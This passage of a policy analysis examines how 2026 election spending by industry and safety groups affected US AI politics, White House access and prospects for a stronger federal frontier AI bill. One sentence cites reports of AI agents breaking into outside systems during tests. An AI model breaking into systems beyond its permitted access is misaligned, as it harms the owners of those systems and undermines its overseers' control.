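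The results may also have reduced politicians' fear of the industry. Fairshake's power came partly from its claim to have defeated Sherrod Brown in 2024, and in 2026 he won despite $64 million spent against him. White and Hashim expect members of Congress to worry less about such threats. That would help safety groups, but it would also make politicians less afraid of Public First, which makes the same kind of threat.

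There is very little evidence on whether neutral advisers lost access as a result. Members of Congress generally don't publish lists of the people they meet, so outsiders would rarely hear that an institute had stopped getting invitations, and the institute itself might not know why. The best-documented relationship is between Carson and Trahan. In the same month as ARI's advertisements, Trahan endorsed new transparency rules for frontier developers that Carson had helped develop, so the attack evidently didn't stop her from supporting his ideas. But Carson is a former member of her party's House caucus, and a think tank without his connections might not recover as easily.

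Access to the White House in the autumn seems to have depended on things other than campaigns and election spending. In September, President Trump, who had dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax", signed a voluntary accord on frontier safety with the heads of leading AI companies. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes what came before it: a researcher's widely shared resignation from Anthropic, a call by the company's chief executive to slow development, and new reports of AI agents breaking into outside systems during tests. Campaigners may have made officials more alert to these events, but the companies' own behavior and statements are a simpler explanation.

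### Whether waiting for a better bill paid off

According to Leicht, ARI opposed the June draft partly because it expected a better offer later. The midterms made a better offer more likely. Hashim predicts that in early 2027 Congress will pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing, government approval for the most powerful models and narrower preemption. On the morning after the election, he thought the Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and so need only four Republican votes to reach 60.

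If that happens, ARI will have been right to wait, though largely because of a Democratic wave it didn't cause. The prediction also depends on Trump, who would have to sign the bill. Hashim thinks Trump might sign, because he hates losing and may blame the advisers who led him to a loss, but admits that nothing about Trump is certain. If he vetoes it, the states will keep their laws and the country will still have no federal rules for frontier AI. Whether that is better than the bargain Trahan offered depends on how well the state laws work and how soon dangerous systems arrive.
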